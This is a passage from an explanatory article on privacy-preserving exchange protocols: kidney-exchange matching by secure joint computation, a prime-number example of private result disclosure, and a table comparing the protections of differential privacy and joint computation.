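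The faster protocol is greedy, so it can miss transplants. In tests on American patient data, a single run with more than 50 pairs found about 80% of the maximum on average. The loss is smaller over time because unmatched pairs can match in a later run. In five-year simulations with daily runs, the protocol achieved between 97% and almost 100% of the transplants that an exact method without privacy would have arranged. With one run every 120 days, it achieved only 62% to 88%.

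Breuer and colleagues accept that a country with a working programme may not tolerate any loss. Their case is stronger where distrust prevents kidney exchange altogether. The 2023 protocol also leaves out chains, but *Efficient Integration of Exchange Chains in Privacy-Preserving Kidney Exchange* (Breuer, Meyer and Wetzel, 2024) adds them.

In Wüller's protocol, the participants' own computers process the encrypted lists, without separate servers. They test every possible set of trades and choose one of the best at random. The protocol then uses prime numbers to let each participant learn her own part without learning anyone else's. Suppose Anna has the primes 2, 3 and 5, Beth has 7, 11 and 13, and Carol has 17, 19 and 23. Each secretly decides what her primes stand for. Anna's 3 might mean "receive from Beth, give to Carol". If the computers announce 663, which is 3 × 13 × 17, everyone can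 see that Anna's number is 3, but only Anna knows what it means.

*Privacy-preserving multi-party bartering secure against active adversaries* (Wüller, Meyer and Wetzel, 2018) presents a version that is secure even if a majority of the participants collude and cheat. The method is practical only for small groups, because the number of possible reassignments grows quickly with the number of participants. Wüller therefore uses it as one component of a larger system in which people arrive over time.

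### Which threats each method answers

Joint computation hides the lists while the computers clear the exchange, whereas differential privacy limits what people can infer from the results.

| Threat | Marginal differential privacy | Joint differential privacy with spare items | Joint computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator or a hacker reads the lists | No | No | Yes |
| The operator changes the result to help a friend | No | No | Yes, in versions that withstand cheating |
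| A participant draws conclusions from her own result | Yes | Yes | No |
| All the other participants compare results | No | Yes | No |

In principle, several servers could run one of the noisy rules together, which would combine the protections. But this would not help an exchange of unique items, such as most holiday homes, because differential privacy would prevent nearly all trades. The operator of such an exchange can still tell each participant only about their own trade and delete the lists afterwards, but participants then have less evidence that the operator followed the rule.
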